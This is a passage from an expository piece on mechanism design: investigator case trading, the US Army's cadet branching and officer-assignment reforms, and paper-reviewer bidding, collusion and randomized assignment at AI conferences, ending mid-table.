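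The gains also depend on whether investigators like the work they are good at. In a version of the model with many investigators, the gain shrank by a third when those with a comparative advantage in high-risk cases tended to dislike such cases most, and grew by 11% when they tended to dislike them least.

The office could get better decisions by ignoring preferences and keeping the number of cases per investigator fixed. Kay would take Jon's 10 high-risk cases in exchange for only 10 low-risk ones, raising her workload from 50 to 60 and reducing his from 70 to 40. Under such a rule, 22% of investigators lost at least a tenth of their welfare in the 2024 simulation, and 27% did in the revision. Investigators in the top quarter for both the relative burden of high-risk cases and comparative advantage in them lost 60% on average, so the office would put the most pressure to leave on its best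 people for difficult cases.

All these results come from a simulation using past cases, and the survey they rely on had a response rate of at most 27%. The simulation also assumes that investigators who specialise will perform as they did with a mixture of cases. Baron and colleagues note that an office would have to work out how to explain the mechanism and how to help investigators quantify their relative cost before using it.

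### Doing badly on purpose

If the office keeps updating its estimates of ability, investigators might deliberately make mistakes to avoid certain cases later. Baron and colleagues proved that nearly all investigators wouldn't benefit from doing slightly worse work on the kind of case they chose to specialise in. Suppose Kay's work on high-risk cases gets worse and her first rate falls from 3 to 2.5. To give up her 30 low-risk cases, she would have to take 12 extra high-risk cases instead of 10, and her workload would rise from 40 to 44.

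Jon has more to gain from doing badly. If he handles high-risk cases poorly, the formula lowers his second rate, because the office has less reason to keep him on them. At a rate of 2.5, he would take on 25 low-risk cases instead of 30, and his workload would fall from 60 to 55. But to have high-risk cases to mishandle, he would first have to keep his usual caseload for a year, with a workload of 70 instead of 60. Saving 5 in each later year, he would make up for the extra work after two more years. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule out such plans, though they point out that the first step leaves the investigator worse off.

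A related problem is that the office can't tell whether Jon has improved if he never gets another high-risk case. Baron and colleagues suggest giving every investigator at least a few cases of each kind, and keeping new recruits on rotation until the office has enough data about them. Jon would then get a few high-risk cases, which he could handle badly.

An investigator could benefit from a large drop in quality even without a plan of this kind. In the model, an investigator who does badly enough on both kinds of case gets no cases and keeps the same salary. The theorem covers only small changes, so it doesn't rule this out.

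### When choice helps the principal

Letting agents choose gives the principal less control over who does what. Valenzuela-Stookey (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice*, asks when this is worthwhile for a principal who knows how well each agent does each task but must respect a status quo.

Suppose the office knows only that each investigator finds a high-risk case between 1 and 4 times as burdensome as a low-risk one. It wants to move one high-risk case from Jon to Kay and some low-risk cases from Kay to Jon, without asking either of them. It must take at least 4 low-risk cases from Kay to be sure she isn't worse off, but it can give Jon at most 1 to be sure he isn't. No compulsory swap can meet both conditions, so the office has to keep the current assignment unless it gives them a choice.

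Suppose the office offers Kay and Jon a voluntary swap at a rate of 2.5. Both accept if Kay's relative cost is below 2.5 and Jon's is above it, which happens a quarter of the time if the costs are independent and spread evenly. The office can offer the reverse swap if this one would lead to worse decisions, or choose another rate if it would make no difference. This approach fails only if Kay and Jon are equally good at both kinds of case.

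Valenzuela-Stookey proves a general version for any number of agents and kinds of task. The proof assumes that all agents' costs lie in the same limited range and that every agent has some of each task under the status quo. Letting agents choose then improves on the status quo whenever they differ in ability and the principal is unsure of their preferences. A simple swap between two agents is enough for some improvement, and it is obviously strategy-proof. More complicated mechanisms may achieve larger gains, but if any mechanism can improve on the status quo, an obviously strategy-proof one can too.

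### Why the options are rays

The two-rate design belongs to a broad class that Valenzuela-Stookey calls trading mechanisms. Each agent picks a set of possible task bundles from a menu, and the principal then assigns each agent one bundle from the set they picked. Agents can always insist on the status quo.

Obvious strategy-proofness severely restricts these menus. First, every option must include the agent's usual tasks, because those are the only tasks left if all the other agents keep theirs.

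Second, each option must fix the exchange rate and leave only the size of the trade to the principal. Suppose the office offered Ida extra high-risk cases at a rate it would choose later, between 1.5 and 3. With her relative cost of 2, she would gain at a rate of 3 and lose at 1.5. Accepting could leave her worse off than keeping her usual caseload, and refusing could mean missing a gain, so neither choice is obviously best. On a graph with one axis for each kind of task, an option with a fixed rate is a ray, a straight line running in one direction from the status quo.

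Third, no agent may find two rays attractive at once, so the first rate must not be higher than the second. If Ida's first rate were 3 and her second 1.5, she could gain by trading either way, saving 1 for each high-risk case she took on and 0.5 for each one she gave up. But the office might carry out only one of these trades, and she would have to guess which.

Two rays therefore cannot relieve an agent of the same kind of task, because someone who disliked that task enough would want both. This limits a menu with two kinds of task to two rays plus the status quo, the three options in the Michigan design. With ten kinds, the limit is eleven options, however many bundles are possible. The only other menu that works lets the principal take tasks away from an agent without giving any in return.

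Valenzuela-Stookey proves that if agents dislike every task, and could dislike one more than another by any ratio, these menus give the principal at least as much flexibility as any other obviously strategy-proof trading mechanism. The principal can then pick the best trades that the agents' choices allow. As in Michigan, the result is never worse than the status quo, even if the principal is wrong about the agents' preferences.

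Two further applications are assigning medical cases to doctors and households to tax collectors. A hospital may have estimates of how well each doctor handles different kinds of case, but doctors would resist a new system that gave them work they liked less. The hospital could offer each doctor a short menu of trades from their current caseload. Finding the best directions for those trades is still a hard computing problem when there are more than two kinds of case. Valenzuela-Stookey shows that in a large market most of the calculation can be done separately for each agent, but does not establish how quickly a computer can do it.

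## Officers and cadets in the US Army

Until 2006, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point picked their branch of the Army, such as infantry or aviation, in order of merit. In the 1970s they gathered in an auditorium, and each cadet in turn chose a branch that still had places. From the 1980s they submitted rankings of the branches, and a board went through these in the same order. As with any fixed order of choice, no cadet could gain by misreporting their preferences.

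Too many junior officers were leaving, so from 2006 the Army also used the system to retain them. Cadets could improve their chances of getting a branch by agreeing to serve three extra years there. *Redesigning the US Army's Branching Process* (Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez, 2024) describes how this change and a later one gave cadets reasons to misreport their preferences, and how a third reform removed those reasons.

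### Offering extra years

Under the 2006 mechanism, cadets ranked the branches and also marked those for which they would serve three extra years. Each branch filled three quarters of its places by merit alone. For the remaining flexible places, it put cadets who had offered the extra years ahead of those who hadn't, and ranked each group by merit. A cadet who had made the offer and got a flexible place owed the extra years.

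Suppose a branch has four places, one of them flexible, and five cadets want to join. In order of merit they are Lea, Max, Nia, Oli and Pam. The first three get the ordinary places. Oli is willing to serve longer and says so, but Pam isn't, so Oli gets the flexible place and owes three extra years. If he had hidden his willingness, he would have got the same place without the extra years, because he ranks above Pam. But his best report depends on hers, because if she had offered to serve longer, he would have lost the place by hiding his willingness.

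The Army also needed to know whether a cadet preferred extra years in one branch to a standard term in another, but cadets couldn't show this on the form. A cadet might like aviation best, then infantry, then aviation with three extra years. If she offered the extra years for aviation, she could get her third choice when her second was available, but if she didn't, she could miss out on aviation even when infantry was full.

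The mechanism could also cause a priority reversal, which economists call justified envy, in which a cadet prefers the assignment of someone with lower priority for that branch. Suppose a branch has eight places, two of them flexible. The cadet seventh in priority offers to serve extra years and the eighth doesn't. Both get in, but only the seventh has to serve longer.

Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez (2021) counted these failures in West Point's records in *Mechanism Design meets Priority Design*, an earlier version of the same study. In the classes of 2014 to 2019, which had roughly a thousand cadets each, an average of 22 cadets a year owed extra service that they could have avoided by not offering it. Priority reversals that the Army could detect from the forms affected 20 a year.

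The Army could correct these cases afterwards by cancelling the extra years. It couldn't detect other reversals, because the forms didn't show how cadets compared longer service in one branch with normal service in another. So for years the Army saw little reason to adopt a more complicated form. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), officers had also dismissed a replacement that Switzer proposed in 2011, which would also have changed an unrelated Army policy.

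### How the 2020 version made things worse

For the class of 2020, the Army let each branch sort cadets into three tiers by how well they suited it, and tier now came before merit. Offering extra service moved a cadet ahead of others in the same tier for every place in the branch, not just the flexible ones. Once the places were filled, the Army imposed the extra years on cadets who had offered them, starting with the lowest-priority cadet, until a quarter of the branch's places required longer service.

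Suppose all five cadets in the example are in the same tier, and both Oli and Pam offer extra years. They move to the front, so the places go to Oli, Pam, Lea and Max. Only one place can require the extra years, and Pam has the lower priority, so she owes them. Oli owes no extra years, yet he gets a place and Nia, who ranks above him, does not.

Nia could have got in by making the same offer, even if she did not intend to serve longer, because Pam would still have been the one who owed the extra years. But Max would then have lost his place unless he made the offer too, in which case Lea would have faced the same choice. If Pam makes no offer, the advice to Oli is reversed, because he alone would owe extra years, for a place he could have had without them.

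Of the 1,089 cadets in that class, 85 owed extra service they could have avoided, and detectable priority reversals affected 75. Another 18 got a branch on normal terms only because they had offered to serve longer. The Army couldn't correct those 18 cases by cancelling extra years, because another cadet had lost the place.

West Point had tried to help by running the mechanism on provisional rankings, showing cadets the results, and giving them six days to revise their reports. One cadet wrote that this "just created chaos", and another complained of having to "play games to avoid force branching".

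Nobody could observe the cadets' true preferences, but the revisions suggest that many cadets misreported them strategically. All three kinds of failure were less common with the final reports than with the provisional ones. The next class had a mechanism that gave cadets no reason to lie. Greenberg and colleagues applied the 2020 rules to that class's reports and found little difference between the provisional and final rounds. They also found that, under those rules, honest reports would have led to 146 cases of avoidable service and 204 priority reversals, far more than the class of 2020 experienced.

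### Ranking the length of service too

For the class of 2021, the Army let cadets rank each branch twice, once with normal service and once with the extra years. It had worried that this would be too complicated, but in a survey 50% of cadets preferred the new form and 21% the old one. The new procedure is a version of the cumulative offer mechanism, in which cadets propose both a branch and a length of service:

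1. Each cadet proposes their favourite combination.
2. A branch fills its ordinary places by priority. It then fills its flexible places, where a proposal of longer service raises a cadet's priority.
3. A cadet without a place proposes their next combination, which may be the same branch with extra years. The branch then chooses again from all the proposals it has received so far.
4. The procedure ends when every cadet has a place or has nothing left to propose.

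In the example, all five first propose normal service. The branch accepts Lea, Max, Nia and Oli, and rejects Pam. If Pam is willing to serve longer, she proposes that and displaces Oli. He then proposes longer service too and gets the place back, since he has higher priority. If Pam isn't willing, Oli never has to propose longer service.

The table shows what each mechanism does if everyone reports honestly:

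| | Only Oli is willing | Oli and Pam are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Oli serves longer unnecessarily | Oli serves longer, Pam gets no place |
| 2020 | Oli serves longer unnecessarily | Pam serves longer, Nia gets no place |
| 2021 | Nobody serves longer | Oli serves longer, Pam gets no place |

Greenberg and colleagues proved that only this mechanism meets all five of these conditions: it is truthful, has no priority reversals, respects the Army's policy on how much priority cadets gain for extra service, leaves no place empty if an unassigned cadet wants it on normal terms, and satisfies the participation constraint. A West Point graduate's outside option is to leave the Army and repay the cost of their education, about $236,000 for the class of 2018.

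Of 994 cadets in the class of 2021, 36 ranked at least one other option between their favourite branch on normal terms and the same branch with extra years of service. The old form did not allow them to do this.

Honest reports also let the Army test policies before adopting them. If 15% of places were flexible, between 38 and 55 cadets in that class would owe extra years, depending on how much an offer to serve longer raised a cadet's priority. If 65% were flexible, the range would be 65 to 118. But getting more cadets to commit to extra years means giving branches more cadets they rated poorly. The Army raised the flexible share from 25% to 35% and strengthened the effect of an offer for cadets in the top two tiers. It also used the new mechanism for ROTC, its university training programme.

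### Deferred acceptance

The cumulative offer mechanism extends deferred acceptance, an algorithm that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. The Army now uses the original to assign officers who are already serving. More than 14,000 of them change jobs each year, and both the officers and the units they may join submit rankings. Suppose three officers and three units rank each other as follows:

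| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Hawaii | Germany | Texas |
| Ray | Hawaii | Texas | Germany |
| Sue | Germany | Hawaii | Texas |
| Hawaii unit | Sue | Ray | Quinn |
| Germany unit | Quinn | Sue | Ray |
| Texas unit | Quinn | Ray | Sue |

A computer runs through the applications:

1. Quinn and Ray apply to Hawaii, and Sue applies to Germany. Hawaii provisionally keeps Ray and rejects Quinn. Germany keeps Sue.
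2. Quinn applies to Germany, which prefers Quinn and rejects Sue.
3. Sue applies to Hawaii, which prefers her and rejects Ray.
4. Ray applies to Texas. Nobody is left without a job, so the provisional matches become final.

No officer in this match has justified envy. An officer has justified envy if they prefer another job to their own and that job's unit ranks them above the officer it got. Ray wants the job in Hawaii, but the unit there ranks Sue higher, so his envy of her is not justified. Gale and Shapley proved that no other match without justified envy would give any officer a job they like better.

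This can leave officers worse off. Quinn and Sue would both get their first choice if they swapped, and Ray would still go to Texas. The algorithm rules out the swap because Ray would then have justified envy of Quinn.

Under deferred acceptance, officers cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, because they are the side that applies. In the Harvard housing draw, a student who ranked a popular house first could lose their second choice as a result. But an officer rejected by a favourite unit can still displace anyone the next unit ranks lower, so trying for the favourite first does not hurt the officer's chances at the next unit.

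Units can gain by lying about their preferences. Suppose Hawaii actually prefers Quinn to Ray. If it ranked them honestly, it would keep Quinn in the first round, Ray would go straight to Texas, and Sue would stay in Germany. By ranking Quinn last, Hawaii sets off the chain of rejections that brings it Sue, its first choice.

The guarantee for officers assumes that they care only about their own job and that their reports don't affect how units rank them. The 2020 cadet mechanism violated the second assumption. It used deferred acceptance to assign branches, but cadets could change their priority by offering extra service, so the mechanism as a whole wasn't truthful.

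### A trial in 115 markets

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance* (2023, revised August 2025), Davis, Greenberg and Jones tested the algorithm on 9,577 officers due to move in 2020. The Army divides its officers into separate markets by rank and occupation, such as infantry captains or logistics majors. The researchers worked with the Army to randomly assign 115 of these markets to deferred acceptance or the usual process.

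In the usual process, officers known as career managers made the matches by hand. They typically began with people who had special circumstances, such as a spouse in the Army, then matched officers and units that had ranked each other first, and placed the rest as they saw fit. In the markets assigned to the algorithm, managers also dealt with special circumstances first, then ran the algorithm. They reviewed the results and changed the jobs of 5% to 10% of officers, for example because someone lacked a qualification. Managers used the algorithm in about 91% of the markets assigned to it and 14% of the others.

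The last three columns show the effect of assigning a market to deferred acceptance, in percentage points where the first column gives a percentage:

| | Usual process | All markets | New managers | Experienced managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers with justified envy | 9.6% | −3.2 | −3.3 | −3.2 |
| Manual changes per officer | 1.38 | −0.49 | −0.66 | −0.32 |
| Days until matches were final | 25 | −3.4 | −6.5 | +1.3 |
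| Left the Army by September 2021 | 6.6% | −1.1 | −1.9 | +0.6 |
| Left the Army by September 2022 | 15.1% | −0.3 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Top evaluations in first year | 48.3% | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Promoted by September 2022 | 29.6% | +0.5 | +2.9 | −3.0 |

Across all markets, only the effects in the first four rows are statistically significant. The clearest gains are a one-third drop in justified envy and 35% fewer manual changes. Some justified envy remained because managers overrode the algorithm, and a single change can cause justified envy for several officers.

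The evidence on attrition is weaker. The first-year reduction of 1.1 points, a sixth of all departures, is not significant after a correction for testing several retention outcomes. By the second year the reduction was almost zero, with a confidence interval from 1.5 points fewer departures to 0.9 points more. Officers in the algorithm's markets also got jobs that they had ranked 1.3 places higher on average, but this result isn't significant after the same kind of correction. They reported no clear difference in satisfaction.

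Just over half of the managers had never matched a market before. In their markets, the algorithm reduced first-year departures and raised promotions, and these effects differed significantly from those under experienced managers. This is consistent with the algorithm making up for inexperience. However, the Army didn't assign managers to markets at random, so the new managers' markets may have differed in other ways.

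### Agreeing on a first choice

The gains were modest partly because the two methods often produced the same matches. About 45% of matches in both groups were between an officer and a unit that had ranked each other first. Deferred acceptance always makes such matches, and the Army had told career managers to try to honour them.

So many mutual first choices would be good news if they reflected true preferences, but officers and units could have agreed on them in advance. Davis and colleagues tested for this using units that advertised several identical jobs and had to rank officers separately for each one. An officer had no reason to prefer one of these listings to another, so without communication the choice should have been random. Instead, when a unit had ranked an officer first for one of its identical jobs and the officer had ranked one of them first, they picked the same listing just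 over 90% of the time. This was more than double the rate expected by chance, and 44 percentage points above the highest rate in 10,000 simulations.

The test shows that officers and units talked, but not that officers misreported their preferences, because an officer who honestly liked the unit best would also have made sure to pick the right listing. Evidence of misreporting comes from surveys. After the match, only 69% of officers said that their top-ranked job was the one they would choose if the Army guaranteed them any job in their market. The share was about the same with and without the algorithm. Only 54% of officers answered that survey, and some may have changed their minds since submitting their rankings. Another survey, taken while the market was still open, had an 88% response rate, and in it the share was about 84%.

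Davis and colleagues use an example with three officers and three jobs to show how talking can make lying worthwhile. All the officers like job A best, then B, then C. The units offering A and C rank the officers at random. The unit offering B prefers anyone who ranks it first, and it knows who does.

Suppose jobs A, B and C are worth 10, 8 and 0 to each officer. If all three officers rank the jobs honestly, each has an equal chance of every job and expects 6 on average. If one of them ranks B first instead, the unit ranks that officer first in return, and the officer is certain to get B, worth 8. The other two then compete for A and C, worth 5 on average, so they do better by ranking B first too. Once all three rank B first, each again has an equal chance of every job and expects 6, but the Army now has three false rankings. No officer gains by returning to an honest ranking alone, because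 that officer would expect only 5.

The algorithm hasn't changed in this example, but the proof of truthfulness fails because the officer's report now affects the unit's ranking. In practice, a unit can't see an officer's full ranking and has to trust the officer's promise, but people who may work together again have reason to keep their word. The Army's website also showed units when an officer had placed one of their jobs in the top tenth of the market. More than half of officers said they had moved a job up for this reason.

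If communication between officers and units limits the algorithm's benefits, those benefits should be larger where the two have less contact. Davis and colleagues used the number of officers each unit ranked in other markets as a rough measure of contact. Where units ranked fewer, deferred acceptance reduced departures over two years by 1.8 points and made officers' reports more truthful. Where units ranked more, departures rose by 0.9 points, which is not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two groups is only just significant, and it is one of many comparisons.

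The Army adopted deferred acceptance for all these markets after the trial. Before the 2021 round, it required participants to agree not to ask each other for their rankings, but mutual first choices still became more common than in the trial. In 2020, 66% of officers in the markets that had tested the algorithm said they had changed their rankings to try to secure a mutual first choice, and in 2021 the figure was 58%.

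### Other reasons to misreport

Some officers gave false rankings for reasons other than coordination. Among officers who said in 2020 that they had not changed their rankings to secure a mutual first choice, 34% would have put a different job first if the Army had guaranteed it to them. In 2021, 25% of such officers said the job they ranked first was not their true favourite.

Some of these officers probably didn't understand that ranking jobs honestly was safe. Unlike the Michigan mechanism, deferred acceptance is not obviously strategy-proof. Depending on the other rankings, an honest ranking can get an officer their last choice and a false one can get them their second, so it takes an argument to see that lying can't help. Officers may also have avoided jobs they thought they were unlikely to get. Before the 2021 round, one career manager wrote to officers urging them not to do this.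 People make such mistakes even when they have nothing to gain, as did the applicants in the opening section who ranked an unfunded place above the same place with funding.

The trial can't show how much misreporting came from confusion and how much from coordination between officers and units, because the Army didn't let the researchers test what officers understood. Some officers do seem to have understood the case for ranking truthfully, since the share who said that their rankings always reflected their true preferences was 24% under the usual process and 2.4 points higher under the algorithm. Better explanations might help confused officers, but they wouldn't stop an officer from misreporting after correctly working out that a promise to a unit will help.

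Davis and colleagues expect less coordination where test scores, lotteries or other fixed rules determine one side's rankings. West Point is closer to this than the officers' market is. Branches rank cadets by tier and merit, and set the tiers before cadets submit their preferences. After that, a cadet can't move up by promising to rank a branch first. But branches interview cadets before rating them, and a promise made then might still help.

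## Reviewers bidding for conference papers

Large computer-science conferences ask thousands of volunteers to review submitted papers. For the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the organisers began by matching 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers. The organisers are the principal here. They can estimate each reviewer's expertise, but only the reviewer knows which papers they want to review and why.

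Every pair of reviewer and paper gets a similarity score, which predicts how good the review would be. Software first compares the paper with the reviewer's past work, which gives a text score between 0 and 1. Reviewers then look through the submissions and bid. No money is involved, and a bid only states how much the reviewer wants a paper. As Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, AAAI combined the two as

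similarity = (text score)ᵉ,

where the exponent *e* is 0.25 for an "eager" bid, 0.4 for "willing", 0.67 for "in a pinch", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". A text score of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.84 with an eager bid and almost zero with an unwilling one.

The standard method then chooses the assignment with the highest total similarity:

maximise Σ *S*(*r*, *p*) × *x*(*r*, *p*),

where *S* is the similarity of reviewer *r* and paper *p*, and *x* is 1 if the reviewer gets the paper and 0 otherwise. Each paper must get a fixed number of reviewers, and no reviewer may exceed a maximum load. As with robots that take one task each, a computer can find the exact optimum quickly.

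### What a false bid gains

Suppose two reviewers must take one paper each, and they have these text scores:

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Uma | 0.49 | 0.64 |

If nobody bids, Tom gets paper 1 and Uma gets paper 2, for a total of 1.45. The reverse assignment would total 1.13. If Uma makes an eager bid for paper 1, her similarity for it rises to 0.84 and the reverse assignment totals 1.48, so she gets the paper. Tom could have kept it by also making an eager bid, which would have raised the total for the original assignment to 1.59. But Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* that many papers receive very few positive bids, so a single bid can decide who reviews them.

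Uma may want to avoid paper 2 because it looks tedious. If she claimed to be unwilling to review it, she would also get paper 1, much as Ben escaped task Z in the opening section by exaggerating how burdensome it would be. Not bidding may reduce her workload too. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, some reviewers received one paper or none, and Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that most of these reviewers had no text scores or had not bid.

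Or she may want paper 1 in particular, to praise a friend's work or block a rival's. She then cares more about the review than the effort of writing it, and she gains from a decision that the assignment rule doesn't control.

Bids strongly influence assignments in practice. At AAAI 2021, 77.4% of assignments went to reviewers who had bid positively on the paper, and the organisers estimated that about four fifths of these might not have happened without the bid. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated one dishonest reviewer using data from ICLR 2018, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. The reviewer with the eighth-highest text score for a paper never got it without bidding and always got it by bidding strategically. Strategic bidding also worked for the hundredth-ranked reviewer more than a quarter of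 the time.

Nobody knows how common such bids are, but they do happen. Investigators in one community of the Association for Computing Machinery found that reviewers and authors had colluded to bid for and support each other's papers. NeurIPS acknowledged in its 2026 handbook that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in past years. In August 2026, AAAI (2026) told its members that it had received evidence of people arranging reciprocal bids outside the conference's system.

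### Capping the chance of any match

In 2020, Jecmen and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed assignment with a lottery. In the formula above, *x* becomes the probability that a reviewer gets a paper, and the organisers require that no *x* exceeds a cap *Q*. The problem is still a linear programme. A reviewer's chance of getting a particular paper is then at most *Q*, however they bid.

For Tom and Uma, the cap has these effects:

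| Cap | Uma's chance of paper 1 without a bid | With an eager bid | Expected total without bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 90% | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1.29 |

The organisers then draw an actual assignment. They adjust the probabilities together, because drawing each pair separately could give both reviewers paper 1. With a cap of 0.9 and no bids, they can raise Tom's chance of paper 1 and Uma's chance of paper 2 by 0.1 each and lower the other two chances by 0.1, so that Tom gets paper 1 and Uma gets paper 2. Or they can move all four chances by 0.9 in the opposite direction, so that Tom gets paper 2 and Uma gets paper 1. They choose the first option with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, so each pair keeps its intended chance.

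With more reviewers and papers, the computer looks for a loop of unsettled pairs that alternates between reviewers and papers. It alternately raises and lowers the probabilities around the loop, so every paper keeps its number of reviewers. Each round settles at least one probability at 0 or 1, or fills or empties a reviewer's remaining capacity. The computer repeats this until every probability is settled.

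A cap alone often leaves the probabilities more concentrated than they need to be. Suppose three reviewers are equally good matches for three papers. With a cap of 1/2, giving each reviewer a one-third chance of every paper scores the same in the programme as giving each a one-half chance of two papers. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) make each additional bit of probability count for less. If a probability *x* counts as *x* − 0.1*x*², three chances of 1/3 count for 0.967 in total and two chances of 1/2 for 0.95, so the programme spreads the chances evenly without reducing similarity.

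The loss depends heavily on the cap. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, tested a cap of 0.9 on four datasets, and the cap alone kept between 99.2% and 99.9% of the highest possible similarity. The table compares some of the measured results:

| Data | Method | Cap | Similarity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018, text scores only | Cap alone | 0.5 | 90.8% |
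| ICLR 2018, with simulated bids | Cap alone | 0.9 | 99.5% |
| ICLR 2018, with simulated bids | Cap and spreading | 0.9 | 98.8% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | Cap and spreading | 0.9 | 98% |

These figures measure predicted similarity, which is only a stand-in for how good the reviews turn out to be.

AAAI has used the capped programme at several conferences, and OpenReview, the website that many conferences use to manage reviewing, offers it. NeurIPS adopted the version with spreading in 2024 and used it again in 2025. AAAI returned to a fixed assignment in 2025, then adopted a new lottery in 2026 that also penalises two-cycles, in which two people review each other's papers. In the first round of reviewing, the new lottery kept 97.2% of the highest possible similarity. It reduced the number of two-cycles based on mutual bids from 950 to 0, and the number of pairs of past co-authors reviewing the same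 paper from 1,028 to 158.

Even with these measures, a reviewer can gain by bidding dishonestly. At a cap of 0.9, Uma's false bid raises her chance of getting the paper from 10% to 90%. Conferences have kept most of their assignment quality partly by setting the cap so high that it guarantees little protection against a single determined reviewer. Spreading can lower the chances further, but at NeurIPS 2024 the most likely reviewer for a paper still had an 86% chance, on average, of being assigned it.

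### Dropping bids or limiting their weight

If the organisers ignored bids, nobody could gain by lying in one, but the organisers would lose information that text matching misses, such as a reviewer's new interests. Reviewers also report more confidence in their reviews of papers they bid on. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah show in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* that colluders can manipulate text-matching scores too.

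Some conferences require each reviewer to bid positively on several papers, so that no single bid stands out. In their 2022 comparison of defences, Jecmen and colleagues note that a strategic reviewer can satisfy this rule and still favour one paper. A method by Wu and colleagues uses everyone's bids to learn how interest depends on features such as text scores and subject areas, then assigns papers by predicted interest. A single bid, honest or not, therefore has little effect. Jecmen and colleagues tested this method by removing the bids of 1,000 reviewers, one reviewer at a time, and more than half of those reviewers got the same papers. Under a standard method, the median reviewer's list differed by two papers, counting both gains and losses. Reviewers whose bids change nothing have little reason to spend time bidding.

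Another option is to show each reviewer a random half of the papers and assign them only papers from that half. This also limits a reviewer's chance of getting any particular paper to 50%. However, the linear programme with a cap of 0.5 finds the best lottery within that limit, so for the same similarity scores its lottery is always at least as good.

Banning two-cycles reduced total similarity by only 0.01% at AAAI 2021, and requiring reviewers of the same paper to come from different regions reduced it by 0.85%. But a ban on two-cycles doesn't stop someone acting alone against a rival, groups larger than two, or people who return the favour at another conference.

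### Looking for suspicious bids

Organisers could also search the bids for groups of reviewers who favour each other's papers, but this is difficult because researchers in a small field have good reasons to bid on each other's work. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested existing fraud-detection algorithms on two realistic sets of bids in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*. Even when ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, no algorithm produced a list of suspects that overlapped with the true group by more than 31%. In one dataset, colluders could be assigned up to 30% of each other's papers without being detected.

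Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *CABAL*, a simulated conference with language models as reviewers. In one test with 18 colluders among 140 reviewers, an algorithm found 16 of the colluders but flagged 89 reviewers in total. Another algorithm, which used only the strongest bids, flagged about four reviewers on average. About three of those were colluders, so it missed most of the group.

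Because most reviewers are honest, even a low false-alarm rate can lead to many false accusations. Suppose 450 of 9,000 reviewers collude, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Even if it caught all 450 colluders, it would also accuse about 430 honest reviewers.

### Why strangers keep their promises

Most research on collusion assumes that the colluders already know and trust each other. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, September 2026) models collusion between strangers. Xing and Brian had found public posts on social platforms in which reviewers looked for partners to exchange bids and high scores.

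The model has four stages. A reviewer advertises for a partner, the two reveal which papers are theirs, each decides whether to bid for the other's paper, and each decides, if assigned the paper, whether to inflate its score. Whoever reveals their paper first risks being reported.

With only one conference, the arrangement should fail. A colluder who is assigned their partner's paper gains nothing by inflating its score, because the benefit they want depends on the partner's separate review. Inflating the score also takes effort and risks punishment. Both therefore expect an honest review, so neither has a reason to bid, reveal a paper or advertise. This is true no matter how valuable a publication is.

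Repeated conferences can make it worthwhile for colluding reviewers to cooperate. Suppose a colluder gains 10 from receiving an inflated review, loses 3 in effort and expected punishment from writing one, and loses 1 from using up a bid, and a bid succeeds half the time. Each conference then brings an expected gain of 5 and an expected loss of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. A colluder who cheats their partner gains 5 once and nothing afterwards. If the partnership survives to the next conference with probability *δ*, cooperation is worth 2.5/(1 − *δ*), which is at least 5 when *δ* is at least 0.5. In general, cooperation requires *δ* to be at least the expected loss divided by the expected gain.

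If randomized assignment lowers the success rate to 20%, the benefit falls to 2 and the cost to 1.6, so *δ* must be at least 0.8. Making reviews easier to write lowers this threshold. In a simulated population of 20,000 people, 68% could sustain collusion if they wrote the reviews by hand, and 92% could if language models cut the effort by four fifths.

Randomization also makes it harder for colluders to notice when a partner cheats them. A colluder whose partner doesn't get the paper can't tell whether the partner bid and lost or never bid. With Xing and Brian's numbers, colluders must end a partnership after at most five such failures in a row, or a partner could profit by not bidding. Without randomization, the strongest strategy they modelled succeeds 67% of the time, so a partner who bids as agreed very rarely fails five times in a row. A capped lottery reduces the success rate to 31%.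 Five failures in a row then happen to such a partner about 16% of the time, so colluders would too often end partnerships in which both sides had kept their word. Xing and Brian therefore recommend that conferences publish their cap, so that colluders know that a partner who didn't get the paper may still have bid.

They also simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers. Joining a two-person arrangement raised a paper's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. When 5% of reviewers used the strongest strategy, 70 honest papers lost their places, but the average quality of accepted papers hardly changed because the papers that replaced them were almost as good. A ban on two-cycles reduced the success rate of a simple pair's bids only from 31% to 26%, because often only one of the two got the other's paper even without the ban. The lottery was more effective against the strongest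 strategy and kept 96.8% of the honest reviewers' text-score quality.

No conference publishes the data needed to check these results. Xing and Brian had to guess how much colluders value an inflated review, how severely they expect to be punished, and how long partnerships last, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. They also assume that authors can tell whether an assigned partner kept the promise, although conferences hide reviewers' names.

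### The same conference with and without collusion

Zhou and colleagues used their simulation to trace how false bids affect final scores. They created 100 artificial papers and 140 reviewers based on real researchers' profiles, then ran the same conference under two sets of instructions. In one version, every reviewer behaved honestly. In the other, about 20% or 50% of the reviewers who had written papers formed groups of two or three and tried to help each other.

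| | Honest reviewers | Some reviewers collude |
|---|---|---|
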